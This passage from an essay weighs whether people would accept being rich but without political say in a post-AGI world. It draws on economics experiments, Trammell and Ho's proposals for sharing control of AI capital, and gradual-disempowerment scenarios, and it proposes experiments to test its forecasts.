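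The direction of the error is hardest to judge for large sums. The Indian ultimatum experiment suggests that experiments with small stakes overstate how many people would refuse a fortune. But a month's wages meant a great deal to those villagers, and would mean less to someone AI had already made rich, who might refuse them more readily.

### Wealth that somebody can take back

People without a say depend on the goodwill of those who have one, which is probably the main reason to want power in real life. The experiments leave this reason out because the experimenters guarantee the money.

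Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, explain that a basic income might not last, because it depends on the state continuing to support citizens whose labour is worth almost nothing and on firms still having to obey the state. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights probably would not survive either, which would make even shares and savings unsafe.

Trammell and Ho also give the best counterargument, which is that rich countries already spend heavily on people who do little paid work, especially the elderly, and this won't necessarily stop. But pensioners can vote, so they are poor evidence about people who can't. The Gulf monarchies are a better comparison, since they have paid generous benefits for decades to citizens with little political power. Their rulers may be paying partly to avoid unrest, though, and Trammell warns in *Capital in the 22nd Century*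 (2025) that a ruler with an obedient robotic army could suppress a revolution much more easily.

The instrumental reason can be enough on its own. In the illustration, suppose the woman puts no value on control itself, so that her present life is worth −1. Life without a say offers her ten times the income, worth −0.1. But there is a probability p that those in power stop paying and leave her with a tenth of today's income, worth −10. She refuses if

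0.1(1 − p) + 10p > 1

which is true when p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The exact figure depends on how quickly money loses its value and how poor she might become. Still, a fairly small risk of destitution can outweigh tenfold wealth, and none of the control premiums from the laboratory include it.

Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing AI wealth by how much control recipients get over the machines that produce it. Philanthropy gives none. A basic income gives a little, because recipients can vote for whoever taxes and regulates the firms. A state investment fund gives more, and individual shares that carry votes give more still. Recipients would have the most control if each citizen owned some equipment and could shut it down with a "kill switch".

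People who depended on philanthropy would be like recipients in the dictator game, while people with a kill switch would be more like responders in the ultimatum game. Responders get more money because they have a veto, so even people who don't value power for its own sake would have a reason to want a switch. Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that workers have always had such a veto, because they could stop contributing, and that they would lose it once AI ran the factories and fought the wars. Trammell is more hopeful that people could keep some hold over their rulers. He notes that power can also come from being able to destroy things, and he expects that ability to spread widely, though he admits that this is dangerous.

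### Would people choose it?

People on ordinary incomes would probably accept wealth without a say if the alternative were to stay as they are and they trusted the promise of wealth. The gains that writers on AI describe are larger than nearly every price in the election surveys, and most villagers in the Indian experiment took a large sum even when the split was insulting. A minority would refuse at any price, as some Israelis and Palestinians did when offered money for things they held sacred. More people might refuse if the rulers presented the wealth as payment for their votes, and fewer might if the rulers also offered protection from war or disorder.

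Surveys about elections suggest that most people would keep their say if they could be just as rich with it, though the minority who pay to avoid choices in the laboratory might not.

Someone can think a future is better than most and still object to it. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* accepts the AI 2040 scenario as better than most futures, but rejects a permanent underclass that is "rich by 2026 standards" because people could prevent one. So a referendum between "rich and powerless" and "as we are now" would probably give a very different result from one that also offered "rich, with a vote".

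### Would people resist it?

If people who had a vote lost their say suddenly and visibly, they would probably resist strongly as long as they thought they could win. Laurin and colleagues' experiments and the Kuwaiti protests of 2012 both fit this prediction.

A gradual loss would probably meet much less resistance, because nobody would know when to object. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which elections continue but representatives only approve what algorithms recommend, so voters can't point to anything they have lost. The research on attention and the Canadian trial, in which households almost never overrode the company, both support the forecast of weaker resistance. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies profiting from the change could use their money to shape public opinion and policy, which would weaken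 resistance further.

Even a gradual loss of influence might anger people at some point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI progresses without interruption while people slowly lose influence. Public anger could interrupt that progress, for instance if a scandal showed voters how little their representatives still decided.

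How much people resist also depends on what means of resistance they have. Citizens whom nobody needs as workers, taxpayers or soldiers cannot strike, refuse to pay taxes or desert. If AI systems had also taken over policing, people might hardly protest at all, no matter how many of them objected.

### Would people get used to it?

Altman expects people to adapt, and cites how workers changed jobs after the Industrial Revolution. But Trammell and Ho point out that democracy and the welfare state also flourished then, perhaps because industry gave workers the means to organise. Many people were gaining power while they adapted to new work, so their experience is weak evidence of how people would adapt to losing power.

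The evidence on whether people adapt to restrictions is mixed. In small, short studies, people came to accept a restriction once it was certain, but Germans' control aversion to Covid rules did not fade over two years. If the effect of certainty is real, people would begin to adapt once they believed their loss of control was permanent, and hope of a reversal would delay this.

People who never had a say would probably accept having none more easily than people who lost theirs. Brehm's theory predicts this, and the evidence from East Germany and Qatar tentatively supports it. But children would still learn from books and films that people once chose their governments.

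People born without a say might not become the majority for a very long time. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander raises the possibility that today's richest people will stay rich forever because AI has solved ageing. If so, people who remember voting would live just as long, provided they got the same medicine, and a regime that counted on them dying off could wait for centuries.

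### Would people live well?

How well people would live if they were rich but had no say depends mostly on whether they still ran their own lives. If they chose their homes, work, friends and projects, and lost only their say in public decisions, most would probably live well by ordinary measures. Private life could still satisfy the wish to carry out one's own decisions, and autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense does not require a vote. Good medicine and an end to poverty would also remove many causes of misery.

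The forecast would be worse if AI systems or their owners also ran people's private lives, for example by assigning their housing or deciding how they spent their days. Evidence on control in daily life applies much more directly to such a world. The call-centre applicants would give up a fifth of their wages to avoid unpredictable schedules, and the British civil servants with little control over their work had more heart disease. The harm could be large, but its size is unknown because neither study isolates the effect of control.

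Private freedom might also shrink without anyone taking it away. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to displace people in work, art and even companionship. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that it will become harder for people to rise far above where they started. Someone could then be free to choose any project and still feel that none of them mattered. Deci and Ryan count feeling competent as a need alongside autonomy, so their theory predicts that people would suffer from this. Nobody has measured this effect at high incomes.

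### Experiments that would test the forecasts

Researchers could measure how the price of control changes with wealth by comparing lottery winners with people who bought tickets and lost. Because vote-buying is illegal in most countries, they would have to buy a smaller right, such as a vote in a housing cooperative. If the price of control is a constant share of income, doubling someone's income should double the price. In the illustration, doubling income from today's level raises the price more than fivefold, from 0.25 to 1.33 times today's income, so even a rough estimate could distinguish the two possibilities.

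To test whether people value their last few choices most, experimenters could pay participants to give up decisions separately or together. They would offer some participants money to let a program plan their meals for a month, others to let it plan their working hours or leisure, and others to let it plan all three. If people demanded much more for all three than the sum of the separate amounts, laboratory premiums for single decisions would underestimate how much people value keeping most of their choices.

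Another experiment could separate the desire for security from the taste for control. One participant would act as ruler and pay the others a generous weekly allowance, and the others could bid for a vote on the rules. In half the groups the experimenter would guarantee the allowance, and in the rest the ruler could cut it at any time. The difference in bids between the two halves would show how much of the demand for a vote is a demand for security. Trammell and Ho's list suggests a version outside the laboratory, in which people choose between shares with voting rights and slightly more shares in the same fund without them.

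The most ambitious test would be an online community that paid its members well for a year or more. Researchers would randomly decide which groups kept their votes, which lost them all at once and which lost them one topic at a time, and would add newcomers who had never voted. They could compare how many members complained, how much they would pay to get their votes back, and how healthy and satisfied they were. But ethics rules would require letting members leave whenever they liked, so the experiment could not reproduce a loss that nobody can escape.
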